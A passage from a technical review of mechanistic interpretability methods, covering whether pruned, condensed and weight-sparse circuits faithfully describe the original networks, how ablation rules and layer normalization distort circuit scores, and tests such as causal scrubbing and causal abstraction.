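It is harder to establish whether a condensed circuit still describes the original model. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the condensed circuit had 58 edges and 24 heads, 17 of which belong to the circuit of Wang and colleagues. A frozen circuit of similar accuracy needed 256 edges and 61 heads. The condensed circuit also matched the original's output probabilities much more closely, but this is partly because training adjusted the adapter's 2.36 million parameters to match them, whereas choosing 58 edges out of 2,041 takes only about 376 bits.

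A better test is whether the circuit can predict the original model's mistakes, since a circuit that has only learned the task wouldn't fail in the same places. Senthil Kumar used the gap between a circuit's scores for the right and wrong answers to predict which inputs the original model would get wrong. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the condensed circuits had a median of 0.894, compared with 0.645 for frozen circuits with the same number of edges. The condensed circuits did better in 10 of the 11 cases with enough errors to test.

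This comparison favors the condensed circuits because it limits frozen circuits to a size at which they often can't do the task. When the frozen circuits were large enough to do the task, they predicted the original network's errors better than the condensed circuits did in all 11 cases, with a median of 0.981. In four of those cases, however, the frozen "circuit" was the entire network, which predicts its own errors perfectly. These results suggest that changing the weights gives a better description at a given size, while a large enough frozen circuit gives a better description overall.

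The small circuits can also fail when the ablation method changes. Every comparison used interchange ablation, which preserves whatever information the two prompts share. With mean ablation, a 64-edge circuit in one model and a 512-edge circuit in another got every answer wrong on a task about Python documentation, though a 512-edge circuit in a third model still got 92% right. Frozen circuits that cut a similar share of edges had the same weakness, so the new weights probably aren't the cause.

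Condensation changes the rest of the model too. With all edges restored, the typical adapted model was 9% worse than the original on a standard measure of text prediction. The 5% limit applied only to the text used for the procedure's own checks.

### Whether sparser weights mean simpler computation

Changing a network's weights doesn't necessarily make its circuits simpler. Gao and colleagues found much smaller circuits in transformers trained with sparse weights, which suggests that we might find small circuits more easily by deleting most of the weights in an ordinary trained network. Zhang tested this on vision transformers, which classify images.

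Zhang deleted 70% or 90% of the weights and retrained the network to recover its accuracy. For each of 100 categories, Zhang then used a mask search to look for a small set of nodes that reproduced the network's own decisions about whether an image belonged to that category.

The circuits in the pruned networks had about three times fewer weights at 70% sparsity and nine times fewer at 90%. But pruning had removed weights everywhere, so any set of nodes would have had fewer. The circuits' share of the network's nodes grew slightly, from 15.0% to between 15.6% and 15.9%, and they shared at least as many nodes with one another as before pruning. Part of the growth came from retraining, since a network that Zhang retrained without pruning also needed slightly larger circuits.

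This result strengthens the suspicion that Gao and colleagues' sparse models had smaller circuits partly because the models had fewer edges to begin with. It doesn't settle the question, because Gao and colleagues trained their models to be sparse from the start. Zhang suggests that such training can organize the computation around sparsity, while later pruning only removes weights from a computation already organized in another way. Nobody has yet tested this by comparing the two methods on the same vision transformer.

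One of Zhang's side results shows that a mask depends on how the search is run, even when the weights and images are the same. On 20 of the categories, the circuits of one pruned network were 1.5 percentage points larger than the original network's when the search processed images in shuffled order. They were 6.1 points larger when it processed all the images of the category first. Ordinary training is also sensitive to the order of its data.

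Zhang found some of the best evidence that circuits found with the weights frozen capture something real about the original network. Deleting 70% of a network's weights without retraining harms performance on some categories far more than on others. For American alligators, accuracy fell from 92% to 48%. Zhang then restored only the deleted weights in the original network's alligator circuit, and accuracy returned to 92%. Across all 100 categories, restoring the deleted weights in each category's own circuit undid 93% of the total damage, as measured by the probabilities the network gave to the right categories. Restoring the same number of weights from other categories' circuits or from random nodes undid at most 42%.

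The search hadn't chosen the circuits for this purpose, so the result is stronger evidence than a sufficiency score. It also depends on keeping the weights frozen, because Zhang could restore the circuit's weights only by knowing exactly where they belonged in the original network. The result shows where in the network an ability such as recognizing alligators is located, but each circuit has about 11,000 nodes, so we are still far from knowing how the network recognizes them.

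### Whether an explanation needs frozen weights

The condition isn't sufficient for explanation, since masks on random networks and the $B$ node both meet it. Whether it is necessary depends on the explanation's claim.

A circuit with altered weights can't by itself show that particular parts of GPT-2 small do particular jobs, because the same head may do something different once its weights have changed. Senthil Kumar found that frozen circuits of the original models typically contained all of the condensed circuit's edges, compared with 8% of a random set of the same size. This is good evidence that condensation concentrates the task in edges that already mattered. But as Senthil Kumar points out, it doesn't show that those edges still perform the same computation.

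The weights matter less if the claim is about an algorithm. A curve detector built by hand, using none of InceptionV1's weights, still supported an explanation of how InceptionV1 detects curves. This kind of explanation needs evidence that the original network follows the algorithm, which can come from experiments on that network.

Senthil Kumar ran one such experiment on IOI. In the algorithm that Wang and colleagues proposed for GPT-2 small, one group of heads sends the name mover heads a signal marking the name to avoid, so changing that signal should change the answer predictably. It did so 93.0% of the time in the condensed circuit, 73.5% of the time in a frozen circuit of similar accuracy, and 64.5% of the time in GPT-2 small itself. The condensed circuit follows the published algorithm more closely than GPT-2 small does, perhaps because condensation removed some of the backup heads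 that make the original less predictable. It therefore illustrates the algorithm more clearly but is a less accurate model of GPT-2 small, a difference that only the test on the unmodified network shows.

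## Whether the parts keep their roles when the rest is removed

A head in a pruned network keeps its weights but not its usual input, so it may respond to different things in the text or push the answer in a different direction.

Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, found an extreme case in GPT-2 small. They deleted 30% of its MLP neurons, chosen by weight size, without retraining the model. All 26 heads of the IOI circuit remained, but accuracy on the task fell from 94.8% to 17.7%, far worse than guessing, and the average logit difference fell from 2.94 to −2.48. The name mover heads, which normally copy the right name, now favored the wrong one. One of them gave 65% of its attention to the repeated name and only 5% to the name it should have copied.

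Whether these heads changed roles depends on how we describe a role. They still copied whatever name they attended to, but they attended to the wrong name, probably because the signal that steers them away from a repeated name no longer reached them in its usual form. Faumi and Sumanathilaka think the deleted neurons had supplied information about names and positions, though their paper is inconsistent about whether they deleted the neurons with the largest or the smallest weights.

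The deletion also made GPT-2 small much worse at predicting ordinary text, and no search for an IOI circuit would have accepted a subnetwork that gets most answers wrong. A less obvious problem arises when deleting some parts changes what another part does in a way that happens to help with the task, because a search that selects for task performance will tend to keep the change.

The resulting circuit would be false, which is worse than being incomplete. An incomplete circuit omits parts that matter but is right about the parts it includes, so a researcher can fix it by adding the missing ones. In a false circuit, a part plays a role it doesn't play in the full network, or the circuit computes its answers by a rule the network doesn't use. Adding parts may not help, because the explanation is wrong about the parts already included.

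### Replicating the weight-sparse circuits

*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that pruning can produce false circuits. The study, done in the Anthropic Fellows Program, replicates the work of Gao and colleagues. Drori trained four two-layer transformers on two billion tokens of simple stories. One was dense, and in the other three only 1 weight in 64, 1 in 200 and 1 in 500 was nonzero. Drori then searched for circuits on three tasks.

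| Task | Example | What determines the last token |
|---|---|---|
| Pronoun matching | "when leo ran to the beach, he" | The gender of the name |
| Simplified IOI | "when rita was at the house, alex hugged her" | The gender of the first name |
| Question marks | "why do you want that key?" | Whether the sentence is a question |

The original results mostly held up. On the first two tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model at the same loss. On the question task, only two of the three sparse models did, and the difference was smaller.

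The circuits also looked interpretable. In the IOI circuit, for example, one node is negative on male names, and another carries the opposite signal for female names. An attention head copies these signals to the end of the sentence. The head attends mostly to the start of the sentence, so the first name counts for more than the second. The result raises or lowers the logit of "him". Many readers would be satisfied with this account, but Drori based it on the activations of the pruned model. Comparing the pruned models with the originals revealed problems.

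### A circuit for a nonsense task

Drori changed the pronoun task so that the correct next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, as in "when rita went to the woods, when". Nothing in the training text would teach a model to do this. Pruning still found a subnetwork of about 30 nodes that did it with a loss below 0.05, equivalent to a probability of about 95% on the correct word. The original pronoun task needs about 10 nodes for a similar loss.

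The nonsense circuit is false as an explanation of the full network, which doesn't do the task and so has no mechanism for it. But half of the circuit may be real, because the full network does detect the gender of names. The search perhaps only had to find nodes that happened to connect this signal to the logits of "is" and "when".

Zhang ran a similar control on vision transformers and got similar results. Zhang searched for circuits that would give pictures of one class the label of an unrelated class, such as labeling pizzas as alligators. Circuits with 19% of the network's nodes did this for 92.9% of new images. When Zhang assigned the labels at random, leaving no rule to find, accuracy was 52.5%, about chance. The network could already tell the classes apart, and the mask changed how it used that distinction.

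Drori finds it somewhat reassuring that the nonsense circuit is three times larger than the real one. The comparison suggests that the search is easier when the network already does the task. But it helps only a researcher who has run both searches, because someone who finds a 30-node circuit for a new task can't tell from its size whether a nonsense version of the task would have needed 30 nodes or 300.

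A search can also go wrong on a real task if it rewards circuits for correct answers rather than for matching the network. In a vision transformer with 90% of its weights removed, circuits that Zhang trained on the correct labels separated their class from the others better than the network did, by 90.4% to 82.6%. A circuit that corrects the network's mistakes can't be doing exactly what the network does. Zhang avoided this problem in the main experiments by training circuits on the network's own decisions.

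### An attention pattern that disappeared

In one of Drori's pronoun circuits, all the information about the name passes through a single attention head. In the full network, this head attends strongly from the last token to the name. The circuit has no query or key nodes for the head, so every token gets the same score and the head attends to all of them equally.

The circuit still works because the value nodes it kept respond strongly to names and hardly at all to other words, so an average over the whole sentence contains little except the name. The head in the three-edge IOI circuit also attended to everything equally and got most answers right without selecting a name.

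Drori concludes that the circuit misses a crucial part of what the model was doing. The circuit is incomplete if it is meant to show only which nodes carry gender to the last token, because it leaves out the selective attention, and it is false if it is meant to show how the network finds the name. The two accounts also imply different results for a sentence with two names. A head that averages over everything would mix their genders, while a head that attends selectively could still pass on just one.

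### Nodes that changed meaning

Drori also gives three examples of single nodes that behave differently in the pruned and original models.

The weakest example is a node in the first layer of an IOI circuit. It is positive on male names in the original model, negative on female names in the pruned model, and near zero on other words in each. Drori interprets this as a change of meaning, but the node may still carry the same information. Suppose its activation goes from 1 on male names and 0 on female names to 0 on male names and −1 on female names. Pruning would then have only lowered the activation by 1 on every name. Later parts might react differently to the lower values, but the difference between male and female names would be the same as before.

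The other two examples can't be explained this way. A node in the second layer of the IOI circuit is positive at the last token when the first name is female and negative when it is male, and it pushes down the logit of "him", so it looks like a gender detector. In the original model, its activation at the last token doesn't depend on the first name, so it can't be detecting that name's gender there. A node in a circuit for the question task is negative on questions and near zero on other sentences, and the circuit uses it to lower the logit of the question mark. In the original model, its activation at the end of a sentence doesn't predict whether the sentence is a question.

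These two nodes are the best evidence that a circuit can mislead researchers about the parts it contains. Each node has its original weights, but a reader of the circuit diagram would give it a plausible label that is false of the model OpenAI's method was supposed to explain. A researcher who inspected the nodes only in the pruned model would have no reason to doubt the labels.

Drori gives examples of such nodes but no count, so it is unclear how common they are. A circuit in which one node in 30 changed roles would be much less worrying than a circuit in which most nodes did.

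### The wrong rule in many of the runs

The IOI prompts that Drori used in the search always had one male and one female name. A circuit can get these prompts right by outputting either the pronoun that matches the first name or the pronoun of the opposite gender to the second name. On a prompt with two male names, such as "when leo went to the shop, alex urged", the first rule gives "him" and the second gives "her".

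The original model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 0.89 on opposite-gender prompts and 0.81 on same-gender prompts, counting only "him" and "her". The model must mostly follow the first name, because a model that relied on the second name would score close to 0 on same-gender prompts.

Drori ran the search 100 times, varying the starting mask and the order of the data, and kept the 77 runs that reached a loss below 0.15. All 77 circuits therefore did well on opposite-gender prompts. On same-gender prompts, many scored close to 0, meaning they followed the second name, while others did better. The runs used the same network, task and search settings, yet produced circuits that followed opposite rules.

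We can tell that the circuits that scored near 0 are false without comparing activations, because they confidently give answers that the network doesn't give. The search data couldn't distinguish the two rules, as in the three-node example, where two signals always agreed. Adding same-gender prompts would have ruled out the wrong rule. Drori designed the task and so knew about both rules in advance, but a researcher studying a more complicated behavior may not know which two rules the data can't distinguish.

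### What the replication does and doesn't count against

Drori blames the pruning algorithm rather than sparse training. A weight-sparse model could have simple mechanisms that the algorithm fails to find, and a better algorithm might still show that weight-sparse models have smaller circuits than dense ones. The replication leaves that question open because a comparison of circuit sizes means little if some of the circuits are false.

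Drori also used zero ablation, which sets deleted nodes to zero, while Gao and colleagues used mean ablation. Drori switched because zero ablation usually gave much smaller circuits at the same loss, but later thought that mean ablation might have given more faithful ones. With mean ablation, the circuit for a task as simple as matching a pronoun to a name would have had about 100 nodes. Drori's main advice is therefore that researchers shouldn't judge methods only by how small a circuit they can get at a given loss.

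Gao and colleagues do not seem to have replied formally. A commenter on Drori's post, apparently one of them, called the demonstration that nodes and attention patterns change "very crisp", and was surprised that zero ablation gave smaller circuits because "our experiments" had generally shown the opposite. The abstract of the version that Gao and colleagues published at a machine learning conference in 2026 still describes the circuits as validated "with considerable rigor".

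Both descriptions can be fair, because Drori tested new circuits in new models, not those in the original paper. The bracket-counting circuit correctly predicted mistakes that the full model made on long lists, a kind of evidence that the false pronoun and IOI circuits would not have provided. Drori's false circuits were small, readable and good at the task, so the replication casts more doubt on circuits that have only those qualities to support them.

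Another check gave a less clear result. Drori ranked nodes by how much ablating each one alone raised the loss, and found that the circuits contained few of the 20 highest-ranked nodes. Many of the missing nodes were active on nearly all text and seemed to have no particular meaning. Drori suspects that they only keep activations in their usual range, much as a constant would. If so, the circuits are incomplete, but the missing nodes may not matter.

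Another commenter, who works on splitting a network's weights into simpler components, reported similar problems and suggested a cause. In a large enough graph, a search can get almost any result from a few remaining nodes by deleting several important ones whose effects cancel in the right way. Researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire wrote, when announcing their 2026 paper *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, that their results cast doubt on the subnetworks found by most other methods. To address this, they vary which of the unneeded parts they ablate, so that a circuit can't depend on one convenient combination of ablations.

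*The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* looks for the meaning of individual weights in the same models across all of the training text, instead of searching for a circuit on one task. It does this because a part may do different jobs on different inputs.

### How layer normalization amplifies a weak signal

Part of the reason that such small circuits score so well is layer normalization, the step that rescales activations. Leaving out some constants, it divides the residual stream $r$, a list of $d$ numbers, by its typical size:

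$$\text{LN}(r) = \frac{r}{s(r)}, \qquad s(r) = \sqrt{\frac{r_1^2 + \dots + r_d^2}{d}}$$

Suppose that 20 nodes in the full network each add 0.1 in the direction that raises the logit of "him", for a total of 2, and that the scale $s$ is 4. After normalization the signal is 2 / 4 = 0.5. A circuit that keeps only two of these nodes has a signal of 0.2 before normalization. But it has also lost most of the other activity in the residual stream, so its scale might fall to 0.4. The two nodes would then produce the same normalized signal as the original 20, since 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5.

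This makes a circuit more incomplete than false. Both nodes push toward "him" in the full network, but they supply a tenth of the push, and a reader could conclude from the circuit's score that they supply all of it.

Drori confirmed that the residual stream was smaller in the pruned models just before the last normalization. To prevent the amplification, Drori ran the original model on the same text, recorded its normalization scales, and made the pruned model divide by them. In the example, the two nodes would then give 0.2 / 4 = 0.05. Under this rule, circuits needed many more nodes to reach the same loss.

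Freezing the scales had mixed effects on the IOI test with two names of the same gender. The circuits did better on these prompts than before in a wider model, with 3,072 numbers in its residual stream, but worse in a model with 1,024. The drop surprised Drori. It might be an accident of the search settings, which Drori tuned once for each model and used for all 100 runs. At the least, layer normalization isn't the only thing that leads the search to the wrong rule, and freezing the scales doesn't reliably make circuits more faithful.

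Zhang found the same amplification in vision transformers. When Zhang froze the scales, circuits trained on the correct labels lost 22.6 percentage points of accuracy in the original network, 19.2 in a network with 70% of its weights removed, and 11.3 in one with 90% removed. The amplification therefore helps circuits more in some networks than in others, which makes circuit sizes hard to compare across networks.

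Freezing the scales during the search made some numbers overflow, because mean ablation can make some activations much larger than they are in the full network, and these were still divided by the original, smaller scale. Nine of the searches ended with no nodes. Zhang instead divided by the full network's scale or the circuit's own, whichever was larger. This prevents a circuit from amplifying a weak signal but still lets normalization shrink a strong one.

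The choice affects Zhang's finding that pruning a vision transformer doesn't make its circuits smaller. With the rule, the circuits' share of all nodes was 0.77 percentage points larger in one network with 70% of its weights removed than in the original network. Without the rule, it was 0.18 points smaller, a difference indistinguishable from zero. The rule also prevents a circuit from running on its own, because the circuit takes its scale from the full network.

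### How much depends on the ablation rule

Drori's second thoughts about zero ablation reflect an older problem, which is that a circuit's score can depend heavily on the ablation method. In 2024, Miller and colleagues rescored the 26-head IOI circuit in several ways that each seemed reasonable. The original score was 87%, but theirs ranged from below 0% to above 100%, depending on whether they ablated heads or edges, whether they replaced activations with averages or with values from another sentence, and whether they treated all positions in the sentence alike.

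The version closest to Wang and colleagues' proposal, with specific edges at specific positions, had a median score well above 100%, meaning the circuit separated the two names more strongly than the full network did. Using more sentences for each average also raised the score.

The averages also hid large differences between sentences. The middle half of the individual scores could span 50 percentage points, and a few scores were in the tens of thousands of percent, presumably because the full network's logit difference was close to zero on those sentences. Miller and colleagues point out that a circuit can match the network on average by overshooting on some sentences and undershooting on others, in which case it is at best incomplete.

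Two ablation rules can produce different circuits without either circuit being wrong. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer whose weights come from a known program, so we know how it works. At each position in a text, it outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". One edge carries only the position of each character to an attention head. Those positions are the same for every text, so interchange ablation leaves them intact and a circuit can omit the edge. Zero ablation removes them, so the circuit must include the edge.

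Miller and colleagues found that three automated search methods perfectly recovered the circuit that interchange ablation requires when all three chose among edges. Earlier researchers had concluded that the methods couldn't fully recover the correct circuit. They had compared the methods' results, which came from interchange ablation, with the zero-ablation circuit.

Both circuits are true of the transformer, but they explain different things. For IOI, Miller and colleagues recommend zero ablation for researchers who want to include what makes the network output a name at all, and mean ablation for those who take that for granted. They later acknowledged that their recommendation of mean ablation assumes averages over similar sentences rather than general web text.

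*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) makes the replacement value less arbitrary by replacing each deleted part with whatever constant gives the lowest loss. The resulting circuits are smaller and more accurate than those found with earlier rules. This is a sensible way to avoid blaming a part for disruption caused by an odd value like zero. But the constants are fitted to the task, and Drori's results are a reason not to assume that smaller, more accurate circuits are more faithful.

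More recent measurements suggest that the choice of replacement value matters little when researchers ablate a few heads, but a great deal when they ablate most of the network. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) reports ablating a few heads in a model that had learned from examples in its prompt to add one to every sum. The model went back to ordinary addition every time, whether the replacement was zero, an average, or a value chosen for each prompt.

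Circuits that leave out most edges are far less stable. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), circuits in models with at least 410 million parameters got at most 0.5% of answers right when the researchers set the deleted edges to zero, but 14% to 68% right with mean ablation. When the researchers replaced the deleted edges' values with values from other inputs, circuits did slightly but significantly better on the range of inputs used to find them, which suggested that they were specialized. This advantage wasn't significant with mean ablation and reversed in two models with zero ablation, so the apparent specialization seems to have come from the replacement values. Senthil Kumar found that the circuits that withstood a change of replacement rule generally kept most of the network's edges.

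A high score with zero ablation can also mislead. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) compares a circuit with other sets of heads in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. One of those sets did very well on several languages when the researchers set the remaining heads to zero, but removing that set from the full model did much less harm than removing the circuit. Perhaps the set did well only because zeroing the other heads removed some that interfere with the task.

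Even when a test ablates one head at a time, its result can depend on the replacement rule if it measures the wrong thing. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranks the heads of GPT-2 small to find the backup heads for the IOI task. Ranking heads by the effect of ablating each alone scored 0.60 with zeros and 0.75 with averages, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Removing a backup head from the intact network reveals little under any replacement rule. A ranking that accounts for what a head does when others are also missing scored between 0.94 and 0.97 under all four rules.

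Researchers can avoid most of these problems by leaving the rest of the network on, but then they can't claim that their circuit works alone. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) studied how a language model's preference between two answers shifts with the number of times each of two symbols appears in a prompt. Ablating 1 to 12 heads removed 66% to 92% of this effect. Since everything else was running normally, the heads had close to their usual inputs. Li and colleagues point out that even if replacing the heads' outputs changes the answer as expected, this doesn't prove that the heads form a sufficient subnetwork.

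### Simplified models outside the training conditions

The wrong IOI rule in Drori's experiment is an example of a more general problem that researchers had already found without deleting any parts of the network. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) simplified the activations of trained transformers and compared the simplified models with the originals on new kinds of input.

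They first trained two-layer transformers on strings of nested brackets, with 20 bracket types and nesting up to 10 levels deep. To close a bracket correctly, a model has to find the most recent unmatched opening bracket. The first layer seemed to compute how deeply nested each position was, and an attention head in the second layer used this depth to find the right bracket.

Friedman and colleagues simplified this head using a common method in interpretability research. They kept only the few directions in which its queries and keys varied most across 1,000 training strings. With only four directions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on bracket patterns from training. On new patterns, the original's predictions were still almost perfect, but the simplified model's often differed from them. A researcher who trusted the simplified model would have thought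 that the original generalized badly.

Another simplification had the opposite problem, because it hid a weakness of the original model. Friedman and colleagues forced the head to attend only to the highest-scoring token instead of spreading its attention. The simplified model matched the original except on strings nested more deeply than in training, where the original was right about 75% of the time and the simplified model did slightly better. Some of the original's errors on those strings came from attention to other brackets, which the simplification removed.

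The discarded directions explain the first result. A few directions were enough to tell odd depths from even ones, which often sufficed for familiar strings, but the model needed finer distinctions for new ones. A version with eight directions made much the same mistakes as the original at depths up to 10, then failed at depths of 11 and 12, where the original often succeeded. This simplified model is incomplete but right about the features it keeps, and adding directions would bring it closer to the original. Forcing all the attention onto one token misrepresents how the original distributes attention, though this makes no difference until the strings get deep.

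The gap also appeared in four-layer models that predicted the next character of code. Friedman and colleagues trained them on Java and simplified one head at a time. The simplified models agreed with the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. Deeper nesting in Java made no visible difference, perhaps because real code contains other clues to which bracket comes next. The largest gap came from simplifying a head that helped copy names from earlier in the code. Agreement on repeated names fell to 75% in Java and to as low as 61% in other languages.

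These experiments simplify one component at a time in small models, so they give only indirect evidence about pruning. Friedman and colleagues expect that simplifying a whole circuit could cause larger errors. Drori's IOI circuits are consistent with that expectation, since some of them went from nearly always right to nearly always wrong when the second name changed gender.

*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen and colleagues, 2024) suggests why the loss is hard to notice. The researchers trained a network to compute an easy feature and a hard one. When they kept only the two directions with the most variation, the network still identified the easy feature perfectly, but it was at chance on the hard one until they kept at least four. How strongly a network represents a feature is therefore a poor guide to how much the network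 relies on it. A simplification that keeps the strongest signals will tend to keep the easy features, and a test of easy cases won't reveal that the hard ones are missing.

Simplification can also produce a false mechanism that matches the original's behavior. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* examines cross-layer transcoders, a popular tool for replacing parts of a network with simpler, more readable ones. In a toy network whose real circuit is known, the transcoder could turn a multi-step computation into a sum of one-step computations, which gave the same answers but left out the intermediate steps.

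Testing a circuit on unfamiliar inputs might not expose an error like this one. Georg Lange points out in discussing these transcoders that two models could multiply any two numbers perfectly by different methods, so a researcher would have to look at the intermediate steps.

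## Tests that separate a mechanism from an imitation

Researchers usually have to examine a circuit's intermediate steps as well as its outputs to tell a mechanism from an imitation. Their tests differ in how many interventions they apply to the circuit and in how researchers choose them.

### Comparing outputs on more inputs

The weakest test leaves the inside of the network alone and compares its outputs with the circuit's. A circuit $C$ is observationally faithful to a network $N$ over a set of inputs $D$ if

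$$C(x) = N(x) \quad \text{for every } x \text{ in } D$$

Comparing the circuit's outputs with the network's on each input is stricter than using a sufficiency score, which averages over inputs. The comparison takes little compute, and researchers have done it in models as large as CodeLlama-13B. Passing shows only that the circuit is one way of producing the network's outputs, which is enough for a how-possibly explanation. Failing is more informative, because a circuit that gives different answers can't fully explain how the network produces its own.

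Adding inputs to $D$ makes the test harder, and it exposed the circuits in Drori's experiment that followed the wrong name. But more than one circuit may still pass. After Méloux and colleagues found many valid circuits in tiny XOR networks, other researchers trained an even smaller network, with two hidden layers of two neurons each, and checked every subcircuit. Several gave the right answer on all four possible inputs. Some of these had the same number of edges, so choosing the smallest didn't narrow them to one. When random noise was added to the inputs, every candidate sometimes differed from the full network, and none was clearly best. Inputs far outside the training range, such as (0, 10) instead of (0, 1), didn't separate the top two either.

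The result also depends on whether one compares answers or logits. The network outputs 1 whenever its logit is positive, so logits of 0.1 and 8 count as the same answer. One of the top two circuits matched the network's answers more often, but the other seemed to follow the network's logits more closely on one of the inputs.

The first network was trained on noisy inputs. When the researchers trained another without noise, the ranking of its circuits depended on the test. One circuit withstood noise better, and another did better on distant inputs. Some circuits were more accurate than the full network on noisy inputs. That should count against them as explanations of this network, but a researcher who scores answers against XOR would record it as a success.

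### Swapping values that should be equivalent

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) tests a precise hypothesis about what a network's parts do by swapping activations in every way that should make no difference if the hypothesis is true. Suppose a network receives three numbers and reports whether either of the first two is greater than 3. The hypothesis is that part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, part D combines the results, and part C is irrelevant. Then A should carry an equivalent signal for 5 and 8, so a researcher can run the network on (5, 6, 7) but give A the activation it has on (8, 0, 4). C can take its activation from any input.

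The procedure works backwards from the output and makes as many of these swaps as it can in a single run. At each step that supposedly matters, it picks a random input that agrees with the original on that step, and then does the same for the parts that feed into it. If the hypothesis is right, the network should do the task as well as before, even though its activations now come from many different inputs.

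Redwood Research tried this on a small transformer that decides whether a string of parentheses is balanced. The hypothesis was that two attention heads check whether the string starts with an opening parenthesis and has equal numbers of each kind, while a third checks that no closing parenthesis comes too early. It also specified where these heads get their information. On a scale where 100% is the intact network's performance and 0% is its performance against shuffled answers, the hypothesis scored 88% when it specified the sources for the first two heads, 84% when it specified them for the third, and 72% when it specified both. A single run of the 72% version could combine activations from 51 strings.

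They also tested the standard account of induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it. In a two-layer language model, this account recovered only 35% of performance. It recovered 86% after the researchers revised it to let the heads compare three consecutive tokens instead of one and to let information travel along more paths. But each added path also rules out some swaps. A hypothesis in which every detail matters would allow no swaps and score 100%, so a score is meaningful only alongside how many swaps the hypothesis allows.

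The swaps use real activations instead of averages because averages can hide coordination between a circuit and the rest of the network. Suppose that on half the sentences a circuit adds 1 to the logit difference and the rest of the network adds 2. On the other half, the circuit adds 3 and the rest subtracts 2. The totals are 3 and 1, both positive, so the network is always right. The rest averages 0, so under mean ablation the circuit is always right too. But when the rest takes its values from a random sentence, a quarter of the runs combine the circuit's 1 with the rest's −2, and the answer is wrong. The full network avoids this error because the rest subtracts 2 only on sentences where the circuit adds 3, so the rest of the network matters even though its average contribution is 0.

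### Weight-sparse circuits under causal scrubbing

Gao and colleagues concluded that their own circuits are not fully faithful by these standards. Causal scrubbing requires any two values with the same supposed meaning to be interchangeable. If a neuron is above some threshold exactly when a variable holds a string, then replacing its value with any other normal value above the threshold should not hurt performance. Their evidence on this comes from an experiment that restricted every node in a circuit to two values. The circuits still worked on many tasks, but not all.

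Some of these failures don't seem serious. One node in the bracket-counting model takes three meaningful values, which correspond to code outside a list, inside one list, and inside two. A label such as "inside a list" is too coarse for this node, but the account of how the model counts brackets could still be right.

The other requirement is that an irrelevant part can take any value it has in the training text. Gao and colleagues found this much harder to satisfy than mean ablation in early experiments, but they still defend mean ablation. Redwood Research had objected that averages can put a network into states it never normally enters, with unpredictable effects on the score. Gao and colleagues reply that such states should hurt performance much more often than they help, so mean ablation is unlikely to make a circuit look better than it is. Another objection is that averaging removes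 variation the network may need. They reply that they also ablated the circuits themselves and performance collapsed.

The reply about unnatural states would be convincing for a mask chosen at random, but a search tries many masks and keeps those with the lowest loss. Even if unnatural states lower the loss in only one mask out of a million, the search will tend to move toward that mask. Drori's false circuits came from such a search, though it used zeros instead of averages.

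### What causal scrubbing can't detect

Causal scrubbing, a procedure from Redwood Research, has trouble distinguishing signals that always agree. One example is a three-node network that computes $A + B - B$ on data where $A$ and $B$ are always equal. The procedure takes all the inputs to a part that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant and gives them their values from the same random example. If the hypothesis is that only the $A$ node matters, the $B$ and $-B$ nodes still cancel and the output is right. The output is also right if the hypothesis is that only the $B$ node matters, because the $A$ and $-B$ nodes then cancel.

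Replacement values from a wider range of text could separate the two hypotheses. Suppose $A$ and $B$ differ in half of that text. The hypothesis about $A$ would give the right output every time, while the one about $B$ would fail in a quarter of the runs. This favors the stricter requirement that Gao and colleagues' circuits didn't meet, but only if all the irrelevant nodes take their values from the same text. If each node took its value from a separate random text, $B$ and $-B$ would stop canceling, and the correct hypothesis, the one about $A$, would fail just as often.

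Networks sometimes contain parts that suppress a rule of thumb when it doesn't apply. On data where the rule always applies, these parts only hurt performance, so a hypothesis that ignores them can seem to explain everything. Redwood Research acknowledges this limitation too.

Middling scores are also hard to interpret. A few months after publishing the method, one of its developers wrote that they couldn't say whether scores of 20% or 50% meant an explanation was mostly right or basically useless. The group also got mediocre results on IOI. Buck Shlegeris, a developer of the method, later described the project's main contribution as negative results about interpretability, which led the group to abandon the field. Others have had more success with tiny models. One researcher who wrote a separate implementation reported that the published account of modular addition held up quite well.

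Failing this test would damage the mechanist's view more than the other three. Someone who regards a circuit as an idealized model can accept 72%, as long as they can say what makes up the missing 28%.

### Predicting how the answer should change

Causal scrubbing checks whether performance survives swapping activations that a hypothesis treats as interchangeable. Causal abstraction also requires the network's answers to change as a proposed algorithm predicts. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) presents it as a theoretical foundation for finding algorithms that faithfully simplify what a network does.

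The researcher pairs each variable in the algorithm with something in the network, then picks two inputs, a base $b$ and a source $s$. Both the algorithm and the network run on the base, but one variable takes the value it has on the source. If $A_{s \to b}$ and $N_{s \to b}$ are the resulting outputs, the algorithm is an abstraction of the network when

$$N_{s \to b} = A_{s \to b} \quad \text{for every pair of inputs } s, b$$

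In practice, researchers report the share of tested pairs for which this holds, called interchange intervention accuracy.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives the example of a small network that takes four inputs, each 0 or 1. The proposed algorithm checks whether the first two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, match, checks whether the last two match, and answers yes if both checks gave the same result. Two neurons compute $x_1 - x_2$ and $x_2 - x_1$, replacing negative results with zero. Their values are equal exactly when $x_1 = x_2$, so the pair can represent the first check.

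For the base (0, 0, 1, 0), the first two numbers match and the last two don't, so the answer is no. In the source (1, 0, 0, 0), the first two don't match. If the algorithm takes the result of the first check from the source, both checks are negative and the answer becomes yes. Copying the two neurons' values from the source should change the network's answer in the same way, and it does.

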